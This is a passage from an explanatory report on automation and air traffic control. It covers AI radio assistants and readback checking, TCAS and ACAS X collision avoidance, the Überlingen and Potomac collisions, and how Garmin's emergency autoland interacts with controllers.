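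The 95 percent is optimistic. Earlier studies cited by Helmke and colleagues found that en-route controllers caught 90 percent of pilots' readback errors, tower controllers 63 percent and approach controllers only 50 percent. Applying each rate to all 20 instructions gives:

| Readback errors the controller catches | Flights that keep at least one error |
|---|---|
| 95% (assumed) | 3% |
| 90% (en route) | 6% |
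| 63% (tower) | 20% |
| 50% (approach) | 26% |

A real flight passes through all three kinds of control, so its figure would fall between these. Errors may also cluster, for example when a radio is noisy or the software handles a controller's accent badly. Fewer flights would then have errors, but those flights would have more of them. Many errors are fairly harmless. More than a third of en-route readback errors involve a change of radio frequency, and usually the result is that the next controller doesn't hear from the aircraft.

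### When the readback catches the error

The calculation assumes that the readback contains the error. Whether it does depends on how the developer builds the assistant.

An assistant's speech recognition might correctly produce "flight level two four zero", but its extraction step might turn this into a command to descend to 21,000 feet. If the assistant composes its readback from that command, the controller hears "two one zero" and can correct it. If it instead repeats the recognised words or plays back the original audio, the controller hears "two four zero" while the autopilot receives 21,000 feet. The second design would sound more reliable because its readbacks would contain fewer mistakes.

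The software should generate the readback from the same interpretation of the instruction that it uses to steer the aircraft. Even then, the readback cannot reveal a later fault, such as an autopilot in the wrong mode. The mismatch warning on the controller's screen is a useful second check because it would catch a wrong altitude setting whatever the synthetic voice said.

An omission in a readback is harder for a controller to notice than a wrong number. Suppose a controller tells an aircraft to slow to 180 knots until four miles from the runway. If the assistant misses "until four miles", it will read back "one eighty knots", which sounds like an ordinary shortened readback from a busy pilot. A human pilot who is unsure may hesitate or sound questioning, but a synthetic voice gives no such clue. Designers can make the assistant ask for a repeat when its confidence is low, but too many of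 those requests would clog the frequency.

If the assistant answers a call meant for another aircraft, its readback will include its own call sign, which should alert the controller to the mistake. But if the intended crew answers at the same moment, the two transmissions may block each other.

Ground software could check readbacks too, though the existing tools for controllers were developed for human pilots. Helmke and colleagues' system found 81 percent of readback errors in real Icelandic recordings. In trials where six controllers made up difficult errors, it found 80 percent, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. In normal operations, only one or two transmissions in 100 contain a readback error, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of all alarms. In *SCOPE*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported 91 percent accuracy with a language model, but on partly synthetic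 dialogue. Such a tool would be most useful against a machine's mistakes if it used different recognition software from the aircraft, because two copies of the same model are likely to get the same words wrong.

### Merlin Pilot and other trials

The best-known demonstration is a flight from Quonset State Airport in Rhode Island, which CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* described in May 2026. The aircraft was a Cessna Caravan fitted with Merlin Pilot, which flies the aircraft and handles the radio. A mock controller gave instructions, and the system answered over the radio in a computerised female voice. When test pilot Matt Diamond said "Authorize", the aircraft turned to its new course. It later flew the approach and landed in a slight crosswind, with the reporter on board.

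The flight shows that the whole chain, from a spoken instruction to a turn, can work in a real aircraft, but it provides little evidence of how often the chain fails. A real controller has other aircraft to deal with and may not be able to speak as clearly or wait for an answer as a mock controller can. Diamond's approval was also a check that a pilotless aircraft would lack. CNN did not report how many commands he rejected, and the flight could have looked just as smooth if he had rejected several misunderstood ones.

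It is unclear from the CNN report whether the system reads back a clearance before or after the pilot approves it. If it reads back first, the controller may believe the aircraft has accepted an instruction that the pilot then refuses, but waiting for approval delays the readback.

Merlin's earlier flights in Alaska involved real controllers and unscripted calls, but the software did less. It showed the pilots a running transcript of the radio and interpreted commands for the flight system, while a human pilot answered the controller. When the software did not handle a command, the pilot entered it by voice or on a screen. In feedback collected by Merlin, pilots reported a lower workload than in the ordinary Caravan, but they were describing the whole system, including the automatic flying. The report's section on language processing counts and sorts the calls but does not score how many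 the software understood.

Airbus has tried a more limited use of such software on DragonFly, its A350 test aircraft. The software transcribed a controller's taxi instructions and drew them on a cockpit display of the airport, according to The Air Current. Pilots can compare the display with what they heard.

Most cockpit assistants in the research literature do not handle radio calls. Those reviewed in *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) mostly monitor the pilot or the flight and offer advice, such as suggesting that the crew abandon an unstable approach. One of them tracks the pilot's gaze and speaks an alert if the pilot neglects an instrument. Its evaluation found that the alerts could interfere with radio calls, a risk for any assistant that talks to the crew while the controller is also talking to them.

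Software that answers controllers is safer to try in training simulators, where a misunderstood clearance only spoils an exercise. People called pseudo-pilots normally play the aircraft crews, and both ASTRA and the Dutch experiment aim to automate some or all of that role.

Merlin is trying to certify its system in New Zealand. In August 2026 it announced that the country's regulator had accepted its test evidence for the flight control computer and the automated communication system, which leaves one stage before final compliance. AIN's *Merlin Clears a Certification Hurdle for AI in the Cockpit* (2026) also reports Merlin saying that it had closed an issue paper on its machine-learned language processing, which handles the conversation with the controller. This is regulatory progress, but it does not give controllers an error rate. Merlin's competitor Reliable Robotics avoids the problem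 by leaving the radio on its automated Caravan to an operator on the ground.

### Questions, weather and tone of voice

Controllers do more on the radio than issue clearances. Of their 453 calls to Merlin's aircraft in Alaska, only 37 required it to change its speed, altitude or path. About 15 percent were requests for information. In 57 calls, controllers reported other traffic, and in 28 they asked the pilot to look for something, usually another aircraft. The flights were under visual rules and mostly to airports without a tower, so the mix of calls to an airliner would be different.

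Some of the questions had no standard answer. One controller, unfamiliar with the test flights, asked how far the crew planned to fly on their current heading. Another noticed that the aircraft kept deviating and asked about icing or turbulence. A third offered a choice between turning to follow another Caravan and slowing by 20 knots. Answering these questions is harder than recognising the words, because the assistant also needs the reason for the deviation, or a way to judge which choice suits the rest of the flight.

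Such questions often lead to a negotiation when weather is involved. A crew might ask to turn 20 degrees left around a storm, and the controller might reply that traffic allows only a right turn. The crew then has to judge whether the right turn is safe and how soon they can return to their route, and may have to refuse. An assistant could phrase the request perfectly but be unable to judge the counter-offer unless it has weather data and some authority to change the plan. In Alaska, the pilots handled this. Once they could give the system a new heading in flight, they did so an average of 14 times per flight, frequently to get around clouds.

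Controllers also listen to how a pilot sounds. If the voice is strained or unusually slow, a controller may ask whether anything is wrong or give simpler instructions. A synthetic voice sounds the same after an engine failure as it does in cruise, so the assistant has to state the problem. Some of the cockpit assistants that Causse and colleagues describe measure a pilot's stress, but they use the measurement to help the pilot. Tone is also lost when software transcribes a controller's speech. A transcript of "turn left immediately" keeps the word "immediately", but if a controller conveys urgency only by raising their voice, the software may respond as it would to a routine instruction.

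### Should controllers know that software is speaking?

A controller who knows that software is answering can adapt, for example by giving one instruction per transmission and avoiding slang. The controller would also know that a calm voice doesn't mean all is well. If an open question got an odd reply, the controller would realise sooner that they need to reach a person.

One reasonable objection to the label is that controllers might check a labelled aircraft so closely that they neglect others, or assume that a computer never mishears. A developer could also argue that the label is irrelevant if a regulator has certified the assistant to perform as well as a pilot, but the assistant could still make different kinds of mistakes, which a controller listening for a pilot's typical errors may miss.

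Developers and pilots have taken public positions on the broader question of whether software should do the job at all. Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, told CNN that the company wants to put AI alongside human pilots and build trust. Jason Ambrosi, who heads the Air Line Pilots Association, a union of over 79,000 American and Canadian pilots, said in a statement to CNN that technology cannot replace the crew on board. Neither addressed what a controller should be told. The American controllers' union has complained about being left out of SMART's development, and that complaint would be stronger against software that controllers had to talk to.

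Controllers already get some information of this kind through call signs. Pilots of very large aircraft add "heavy", which warns of strong turbulence behind them, and controllers in Alaska often called Merlin's aircraft "experimental". A marker beside the aircraft on the radar screen would use no airtime. But either label could go out of date during a flight, because a pilot can take over the radio for one difficult exchange and then hand it back. A recognisably synthetic voice identifies the speaker on every call, which is a good reason for developers to keep it sounding artificial even when they can make it sound human.

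## Collision avoidance systems that override the controller

A controller can assign a wrong altitude that the crew reads back correctly and the autopilot then flies. Two aircraft may then be heading for the same point even though the instruction passed every check. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, for this case, and the crew is supposed to follow its command to climb or descend even if the controller has just said the opposite. For about the next half minute, the controller does not control the aircraft's altitude, and often does not know this.

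### How TCAS works

TCAS transmits a radio signal that makes the transponders on nearby aircraft reply. It calculates the distance to each aircraft from the time the reply takes. A signal needs about 124 microseconds to travel 10 nautical miles and back, not counting a fixed delay in the transponder. A directional antenna gives a rough bearing, and the reply usually contains the other aircraft's altitude.

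TCAS then estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the range by the closing speed, and repeats the calculation every second. Suppose Northline 421 is cruising at 33,000 feet and another airliner is coming straight towards it at the same level, each at 480 knots. They close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they have 48 seconds left when they are 12.8 miles apart and 35 seconds left at 9.3 miles. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), on the Überlingen collision, by the German accident investigators (BFU), gives these as the two alerting times above 20,000 feet. The times are shorter at lower altitudes.

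Time to collision alone is a poor test when two aircraft are closing slowly. At a closing speed of 30 knots, two aircraft half a mile apart are still a minute from collision, but a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also alerts when the other aircraft comes within a set distance.

The crew gets a traffic advisory at the first threshold. A voice says "Traffic, traffic", and the other aircraft's symbol changes colour on the display. The pilots look for the aircraft and prepare to act. If the two aircraft keep closing and TCAS predicts too small a vertical gap, it issues a resolution advisory (RA), such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend". An ordinary climb or descent advisory calls for 1,500 feet a minute, and TCAS can increase this to 2,500 or reverse the direction. TCAS never issues turn advisories, because its bearing measurements are too imprecise.

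When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate through their transponders so one crew climbs while the other descends. The designers assumed that a pilot would begin to respond within five seconds. That leaves 30 of the 35 seconds, in which an aircraft moving at 1,500 feet a minute covers 750 feet. Two aircraft moving in opposite directions could end up nearly 1,500 feet apart, slightly less because neither reaches its full vertical speed immediately. If both go the same way at the same rate, the gap does not grow.

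The protection depends on the other aircraft's equipment, as an FAA circular sets out. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US safety board's final report on the January 2025 Washington collision, reproduces the list, which in simplified form is:

| Equipment on the other aircraft | What TCAS gives the crew |
|---|---|
| No transponder, or transponder off | Nothing |
| Transponder that does not send altitude | Traffic advisory |
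| Transponder that sends altitude | Traffic advisory and RA |
| TCAS in full operation | Traffic advisory and coordinated RA |

A controller can see whether an aircraft is sending its altitude but normally can't see whether its TCAS works. In 2002, an airliner could legally fly for up to ten days with a broken TCAS. TCAS has no information about clearances, so a fast descent to a level safely above other traffic can trigger an unnecessary advisory.

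### ACAS X: advisories from a table

Engineers wrote the TCAS rules by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they built a statistical model of how encounters between aircraft develop, and a computer used it to work out in advance the best advisory for each situation.

A situation, in this sense, consists of the altitude difference, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time to closest approach and any advisory already in force. The model gives the probability of each situation that could follow a second later, since the other aircraft might level off and the crew might respond late. The designers also set costs. A near collision costs a great deal, disturbing the crew costs a little, and reversing an advisory costs something in between. For a situation *s* and an advisory *a*, the total expected cost is

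*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *C*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *C* is the immediate cost, *P* is the probability of moving to situation *s′*, the sum runs over all the situations that could come next, and the last term is the cost of the best choice available there. The computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards, filling in a table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation, looks up the cost of each option, allows for the uncertainty in its measurements, and selects the option with the lowest cost, which may be to issue no advisory.

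In an example with invented numbers, a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory a penalty of 1. If waiting leaves a 0.05 percent chance of a near collision and an advisory now would cut that to 0.01 percent, the expected penalty is 0.5 for waiting and 1.1 for the advisory, so ACAS X issues no advisory. A few seconds later, the chance might be 0.5 percent with waiting and 0.05 percent with an advisory. The expected penalty is then 5 for waiting and 1.5 for the advisory, so the crew hears "Climb, climb".

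ACAS X does not learn in flight, although the NTSB describes its models as based on machine learning. Its table is fixed, so the same estimates always produce the same advisory, and engineers can test it beforehand on huge numbers of simulated encounters. But the system has no short list of thresholds that a controller could memorise.

ACAS X also uses the position and velocity data that most aircraft now broadcast through ADS-B. FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that the airliner version, ACAS Xa, improved safety by 20 percent over TCAS and gave 65 percent fewer alerts. Both figures come from simulations of real encounters. When the NTSB reported in January 2026, there were no in-service results to compare with them because no ACAS Xa system was in operation, although the technical standard had been complete since 2018. European regulators did not accept the standard until March 2025,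 and Boeing and Airbus would not fit equipment that they couldn't certify in Europe. The FAA no longer certifies new TCAS designs, but manufacturers may keep building existing ones indefinitely. Other versions of ACAS X are for helicopters and uncrewed aircraft.

### Who is in charge during an advisory

A crew that gets a resolution advisory (RA) from TCAS follows it, even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction. US regulation 14 CFR 91.123 lets pilots deviate from a clearance without permission for only a few reasons, including responding to a TCAS advisory. The pilot reports "TCAS RA" to the controller when there is time, and "clear of conflict" once TCAS announces that the danger is over.

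There are good reasons to follow TCAS when it conflicts with the controller. Its measurements are about a second old, while a radar picture can be several seconds older, and the controller then needs time to speak. TCAS also coordinates both aircraft, while a controller can only instruct one at a time. The rule has to be firm because, if crews could choose, one might follow TCAS and the other the controller.

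Under paragraph 2-1-28 of the FAA's order for controllers, once a crew reports that it is responding to an RA, the controller must not issue an instruction contrary to the manoeuvre. The controller still warns that crew about terrain, obstructions and other traffic. Suppose Northline 421 is climbing away from the oncoming airliner, and a third aircraft is above it at 34,000 feet. The controller cannot tell Northline to stop climbing, but can warn its crew about the third aircraft and direct that aircraft out of the way. Under the same paragraph, controllers must not assume that nearby aircraft are responding to an advisory, or know about the manoeuvre, unless their crews say so.

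In December 2020 the FAA added a note to this paragraph without changing the wording of the two existing instructions. The note says that a pilot's report of an RA does not prohibit the controller from issuing traffic advisories and safety alerts. According to the FAA's *Briefing Guide* (2020), a safety meeting in September 2019 had found the guidance open to misinterpretation. Presumably some controllers had read "do not issue control instructions" as an order to say nothing, even though the crew might need a warning about a third aircraft or a hill. The list of changes in the August 2025 revision of the order, the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2025), does not include paragraph 2-1-28.

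A US controller resumes responsibility for separation when the aircraft has returned to its assigned altitude. The controller also resumes it on seeing that standard separation exists again, provided the crew has either reported the manoeuvre complete or carried out a new clearance. Under international procedures, which depend more on radio exchanges, the controller resumes responsibility after acknowledging the crew's report that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or after the crew accepts a different clearance.

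The ban on contrary instructions starts when the pilot reports the advisory. A busy crew may not report it immediately, and until they do, a controller who has just noticed the conflict will naturally try to solve it.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots on board was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels that night. A Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Their routes crossed at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, in airspace that Germany had delegated to the Swiss control centre in Zurich. The BFU reconstructed the flights from the cockpit recorders, radar and radio. Its times are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

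At about 21:10, technicians began a planned reorganisation of Zurich's airspace sectors. At about 21:15, one of the two controllers on duty went to rest in a lounge, a practice management had tolerated for years. By 21:18, the controllers' radar was in a fallback mode that had no visual conflict alert and required 7 nautical miles of separation instead of 5. Nobody had told the controllers about the missing alert. The main telephone lines to neighbouring centres went out of use at 21:23, and the backup telephone was faulty.

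The remaining controller cleared the Boeing to climb to 36,000 feet at 21:26:36, and it reached that level just over three minutes later. The Tupolev's crew, already at the same level, called him at 21:30:11. He was also handling a delayed Airbus arriving at Friedrichshafen, on a different frequency and at the next workstation, which he reached by rolling his chair. He tried the faulty telephone seven times to tell Friedrichshafen about the Airbus.

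Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose airspace the Boeing was about to enter, got a conflict alert at 21:33:24. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich but could not get through. They did not warn the aircraft on the emergency frequency because their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller. Meanwhile, the Tupolev's crew had noticed the Boeing on their TCAS display and were trying to work out where it was.

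These were the last 50 seconds:

| Time | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154 | Zurich centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | RA to descend; crew complies | RA to climb; crew starts to descend | |
| 21:35:00 | | | Audible conflict alert; nobody hears it |
| 21:35:03 | | Crew acknowledges the repeated instruction | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
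| 21:35:10 | RA to increase the descent | | |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports "TCAS descent" | | Controller does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | | RA to increase the climb; descent continues | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The controller's first instruction to descend took nearly eight seconds to say, so it ended at about the moment TCAS issued the Tupolev's crew a command to climb. The crew had already begun to descend. Three seconds later the copilot, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out the TCAS command. The instructor, who was in command, replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second call probably convinced the crew to keep descending.

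Nothing in the control room showed the controller that TCAS had issued advisories. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, but he missed the report. He therefore believed that the Boeing was staying at 36,000 feet and that his instruction for the Tupolev to descend had solved the problem. The instruction was a natural choice because the flight plan already had the Tupolev going down to 35,000 feet a little further on.

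The Tupolev's crew had heard nothing from the Boeing since joining the frequency, so they had not learned by radio that it was descending too. The controller also told them the Boeing was at "2 o'clock", ahead and to the right, when it was on their left. The Boeing's copilot had left his seat for the lavatory and was only back, with his headset on, by 21:35:10. The Boeing's crew could hear the controller's calls to the Tupolev but could not know that the Tupolev's crew was disobeying its TCAS.

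According to a Eurocontrol simulation in the BFU report, the first pair of advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against their advisory. But it also found that the international and national rules and the manufacturer's and airlines' instructions on TCAS were inconsistent, incomplete and partly contradictory. As a result, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, regulators and manufacturers had different interpretations of what pilots should do. The Tupolev's crew therefore did not simply break a clear rule.

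The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the common rules, tightened its procedures in November 2003, before the BFU had finished its report. The procedures now require pilots to follow the RA even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre against it. The software changed more slowly. Engineers had developed a modification before the collision. In Eurocontrol's simulation, it would have reversed the advisories in time to save both aircraft, provided that the Boeing's crew had followed the reversal. Airliners received the modification in TCAS version 7.1, which the European Union did not require on existing airliners until December 2015.

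### Advisories on the controller's screen

TCAS can send its advisories to the ground through the transponder. In 2004 the BFU noted that the equipment had this function, but nobody had activated it. Eurocontrol studied its use with controllers in simulators in the years after Überlingen, and a few national services have since adopted it. It is still not required worldwide, and many controllers depend on the pilot's report, as they do under the FAA's paragraph.

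The argument for showing resolution advisories (RAs) on controllers' screens is that crews report them late or not at all, because they have to fly the manoeuvre first. A controller who sees "RA" beside an aircraft can immediately stop giving it instructions and start moving other traffic out of the way.

At Überlingen, an advisory might not have reached the controller's screen in time to help. Zurich's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and the controller repeated his instruction 7 seconds after the advisories. If the refresh was equally likely to come at any moment, the chance of an advisory appearing before he repeated the instruction was 7 in 12, or 58 percent. He would also have had to notice it, and nobody in the room noticed an audible alarm. The display could not have prevented his first instruction, because he began it before the advisories were issued. A faster radar or a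 receiver that picks up the aircraft's broadcasts directly would improve the odds.

Because of the delay, the screen may also keep showing "climb" for several seconds after TCAS reverses a climb to a descent. A controller who warns other aircraft on that basis will send them the wrong way. A short advisory may end before it appears on the screen.

A controller who sees an RA to climb displayed beside an aircraft that is still level may be tempted to interfere, by telling the pilot to hurry or offering a better solution, during the few seconds when the crew most needs silence. It is also hard to decide when the controller's legal responsibility for separation should end. If it ended as soon as the RA appeared on the display, a crew that ignored the RA would have nobody separating it from other traffic. If it ended only when the pilot reported the RA, the controller would see the RA while still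 obliged to keep the aircraft apart. The second arrangement is probably safer, as long as controllers treat the display as a reason to withhold any instruction that would change that aircraft's altitude.

### Crews that do not follow, and autopilots that do

Some crews ignore a resolution advisory because they can see the other aircraft and think it will miss them, though they may be looking at the wrong one. Others respond too slowly or too gently. Any figure for non-compliance therefore depends on how slow or gentle a response must be before the analyst counts it as non-compliant. A crew that waits 10 seconds and then climbs at 1,000 feet a minute has gone the right way but gains only about 420 feet in the 35 seconds available, compared with 750 feet for the response the designers assumed.

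Pilots can also err by overreacting to an advisory. A pilot who climbs at 4,000 feet per minute in response to an advisory for 1,500 may avoid one aircraft but approach another at the next level, creating a new problem for both the controller and the crew.

Automatic execution removes much of this variation. Airbus has offered it since 2009, first on the A380. If the autopilot is on when the RA comes, it flies the manoeuvre at the commanded rate while the pilots watch, and they can still disconnect it. At 1,500 feet a minute, responding five seconds sooner can change the aircraft's altitude by up to 125 feet more. Automatic execution is at about level 7 on the National Research Council's scale, but the system reports its action to the pilots rather than the controller, who may see the altitude change before anyone has mentioned an advisory on the radio.

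An autopilot that can fly the TCAS manoeuvre would not necessarily have saved the Tupolev. The crew was following the controller's instruction to descend, and switched off the autopilot's pitch control in the same second as the TCAS command to climb. With the autopilot off, an Airbus displays the manoeuvre but leaves the pilot to fly it. This kind of automation is better at correcting slow or clumsy responses than at correcting a crew's decision to do something else.

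### Too low for an advisory: Washington, 29 January 2025

The Tupolev's crew received two commands at Überlingen, whereas neither crew over the Potomac River in Washington received a command to climb or descend before their aircraft collided.

An American Airlines CRJ700 regional jet was circling in the dark to land on runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. A US Army Black Hawk helicopter was flying south along the Potomac on a route that passed close to the jet's approach path. The two aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on board. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001 (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026).

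TCAS gives no resolution advisories (RAs) to an aircraft descending below 900 feet above the ground. It still gives traffic advisories, but without the voice below 400 feet. The NTSB report attributes the 900-foot limit to a problem in early versions of TCAS, in which aircraft waiting on the ground to depart triggered RAs in arriving aircraft. Newer transponders can report that an aircraft is on the ground, but nobody lowered the limits. Another reason for caution at low altitude is that a command to descend could fly an aircraft into the ground.

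The jet was at 448 feet and about a mile from the helicopter when its crew heard "Traffic, traffic", 20 seconds before the collision. The recorder does not show whether the display gave the helicopter's bearing, and TCAS symbols do not indicate which way an aircraft is heading. The pilots were hand-flying a turn onto a short final approach, and neither mentioned the advisory. They did not notice the helicopter until about a second before impact. TCAS worked as designed, but at that height it could only tell the pilots to look outside.

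The helicopter had no built-in collision warning. Its crew carried tablets with an app that could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets while flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not receive the app's audio.

ACAS Xa would have alerted the jet's crew about 8 seconds earlier than TCAS did. The NTSB also simulated a modified version that could give RAs at lower altitudes, and it cut the risk of collision by more than 90 percent in the circumstances of this accident. That is strong evidence for this one encounter, but it doesn't show how many unnecessary commands the modified system would give to other crews close to the runway. The NTSB asked the FAA to evaluate lower altitude limits and require them only if they prove safe.

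The tower controller's conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision, 6 seconds before the jet's crew received a traffic advisory. He was working both the helicopter and airplane positions, on separate frequencies, so both crews could hear him but not each other. As the alert sounded, he asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight, and the alarm is audible behind his voice on the jet's cockpit recording. Three seconds later he told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds as he spoke, which blocked the key words. The instructor pilot then said he had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller agreed.

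The controller never told the jet's crew about the helicopter. The NTSB concluded that safety alerts from the tower could have led both crews to avoid the collision, and that the tower's high workload was part of the reason they weren't given. The automated conflict alert had given the controller a reason to question the helicopter's crew, but their answer was wrong, and the alert could not show him that. It stopped 7 seconds before the collision and started again as the aircraft hit. The NTSB recommended that the FAA redesign the conflict alert to better reflect how serious a conflict is becoming, and then train controllers to use it.

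## Emergency autoland and the controller

Emergency autoland is mainly for light aircraft whose only pilot has collapsed. Once activated, the software picks an airport, announces its plan over the radio, lands and stops the aircraft on the runway. It cannot act on anything a controller says, so the controller cannot direct the aircraft for the rest of the flight. A TCAS advisory, by comparison, takes away the controller's control of an aircraft's altitude for about half a minute.

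The American avionics maker Garmin built the first certified system, and no competitor appears to have certified one since. According to The Air Current, the system was inspired by a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew before crashing in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. Controllers could not know where the Learjet would come down, but an aircraft with autoland announces its runway and landing time. Aircraft manufacturers sell the system under names such as HALO, HomeSafe and Safe Return, so a passenger may use one of these names on the radio.

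### From the button to the runway

Anyone on board can start the system by pressing a guarded button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does nothing for long enough, or if the aircraft has been flying erratically and nobody responds after the autopilot levels it.

Loss of cabin pressure triggers autoland less directly. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), a safety notice for pilots, controllers and airports, explains that the autopilot first enters an emergency descent mode. By default, this mode turns the aircraft 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet, though aircraft manufacturers can set other values. If the pilot has not cancelled the mode by then, autoland activates. A controller may therefore see an uncleared turn and descent before hearing any announcement.

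The system waits before taking control, for up to 10 seconds after someone presses the button and for two minutes after an automatic trigger, so that a pilot can stop a false alarm. A pilot can also cancel it at any later point with the autopilot disconnect button. If nobody does, the flight goes like this:

| Stage | What the aircraft does | What goes out on the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Sets the emergency transponder code, 7700, and flies straight and level for 25 seconds unless terrain is close | A Mayday call on the pilot's last frequency |
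| Airport chosen | Turns towards it | Position, runway and time to landing on the last frequency; a shorter message on the emergency frequency, 121.5 MHz |
| On the way | Follows a route clear of terrain and known bad weather | An update on 121.5 every five minutes |
| Within 12 nautical miles of the airport and 10,000 feet of its elevation | Circles to lose height if necessary, then flies a satellite-guided approach | An update on the airport's own frequency every 90 seconds |
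| After landing | Brakes to a stop on the runway and, on most types, shuts down the engines | A warning that the aircraft is blocking the runway |

The 25 seconds of level flight give controllers time to move other aircraft, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*. At 240 knots, the aircraft covers 1.7 nautical miles in that time. The controller first has to take in the Mayday call and find the aircraft on the screen, which may leave enough time to turn one conflicting flight away.

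The software searches for airports within 200 nautical miles, or within the remaining fuel range if that is shorter. It ranks them by runway size, wind, weather, terrain and other factors, and requires a published satellite-guided approach. It is unlikely to choose an airport that handles more than 15 million passengers a year. *Emergency Autoland* (Franklin, 2021), an article on the European regulator's website, adds that when the aircraft is near one of the busiest airports, the software normally picks a smaller one nearby. Tower controllers at those secondary airports are therefore the most likely to receive one of these flights. On the way, the aircraft avoids prohibited areas but may cross restricted airspace, military danger areas and national borders.

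Emergency autoland cannot detect other aircraft, and it does not follow TCAS commands. If one of two aircraft on a collision course is under autoland, only the other responds, so they gain at most about half the usual vertical distance, or less if the autoland aircraft is already climbing or descending in the same direction as the other. The Civil Aviation Authority warns that TCAS may then reverse its command to the other crew.

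### What the FAA tells controllers

The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to controllers numbered N JO 7110.777, took effect in September 2020, four months after the first certification. It lists five items that an aircraft may transmit:

- its call sign
- the fact that emergency autoland is active
- its distance and direction from a nearby airport
- the airport and runway where it intends to land
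- the estimated time until it gets there

The notice adds that the content may vary between manufacturers, and that the system may switch to 121.5 or the airport's common frequency if the controller's frequency is congested. Its sample broadcast also gives a cause for the emergency, which is not among the five items. It begins "Aircraft, N123B, pilot incapacitation".

The notice also warned that calls to the aircraft may go unanswered and that the system does not consider closed runways, equipment on the runway, construction or other possible hazards when it selects an airport. It made a system-generated transmission count as a declaration of emergency, so a controller does not have to wait for a person to confirm the emergency.

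The notice lapsed at the end of 2020, when the FAA moved its contents into the standing order for controllers. The five items remain in *Chapter 10. Emergencies* of the current order, and under *Section 2. Emergency Assistance*, a system-generated transmission still counts as a declaration of an emergency. The two warnings were notes to other paragraphs. A May 2025 copy of one of those paragraphs, *10-2-15. EMERGENCY AIRPORT RECOMMENDATION*, still includes the note on how autoland selects an airport. The FAA's list of changes for its July 2026 revision mentions neither paragraph.

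The warning about closed runways is now too broad for some aircraft. By 2024, newer versions of Garmin's software could read digital notices of closures and reject an airport that was unambiguously listed as closed. But not every aircraft has the newer software, and the broadcast does not identify the version. Even the newest version would not detect a mower that drove onto the runway five minutes ago. A controller therefore has to assume that the aircraft has no information about the state of the runway.

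The broadcast also leaves out information controllers normally need. For any in-flight emergency, the FAA's order requires at least the aircraft's identity and type, the nature of the emergency and the pilot's wishes. Autoland gives the call sign but not the type, and announces a runway instead of a pilot's wishes. Radar supplies the altitude, and a flight plan usually supplies the type. The number of people on board, which rescue crews want to know, may have to come from the aircraft's operator.

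### Clearing the runway and the traffic

Since the controller cannot change the aircraft's path, they have to move other traffic out of its way. Suppose the broadcast gives 13 minutes to landing, as in the FAA's example. With arrivals 3 nautical miles apart at 150 knots, an airliner or business jet touches down every 72 seconds, so about ten could land in that time. The controller can keep the airport open at first, but has to decide which of the ten will be the last to land before the emergency aircraft.

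Controllers have to leave a wider margin than usual for an aircraft under emergency autoland, because it will land even if the runway is still occupied. When an arriving aircraft is slow to leave the runway, a controller can normally tell the next crew to abandon the landing, and a crew that sees the obstruction will do so unprompted. An aircraft under autoland may also land in the opposite direction to other traffic. If it is flying at 120 knots and an opposing arrival is flying at 150, they would close at 4.5 nautical miles a minute, so the controller has to stop opposing arrivals and departures several minutes beforehand.

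If the announced runway is closed for construction, the controller cannot redirect the aircraft to the parallel one, but can call people on the ground to get workers and vehicles off the runway. Calling the aircraft is still worthwhile because someone on board may be listening, and a pilot who recovers can disconnect the system and accept another runway. A passenger with a headset can talk to controllers on 121.5 but cannot steer the aircraft to a different runway.

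The controller also has to allow for a change of destination, because the software can pick another airport if the weather at the first one worsens. It announces the new destination on 121.5. After landing, the aircraft stays on the runway until somebody moves it, so the controller needs somewhere to send the flights that were waiting. Rescue crews should prepare for a medical emergency, as the Civil Aviation Authority advises. They should not assume that the engines have stopped, because on some types the system leaves them running.

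Controllers face a similar problem when a remotely piloted aircraft loses its link. But on an autoland aircraft, someone aboard may be able to take over at any moment, and this nearly mattered the first time anyone used the system in an emergency.

### Colorado, 20 December 2025

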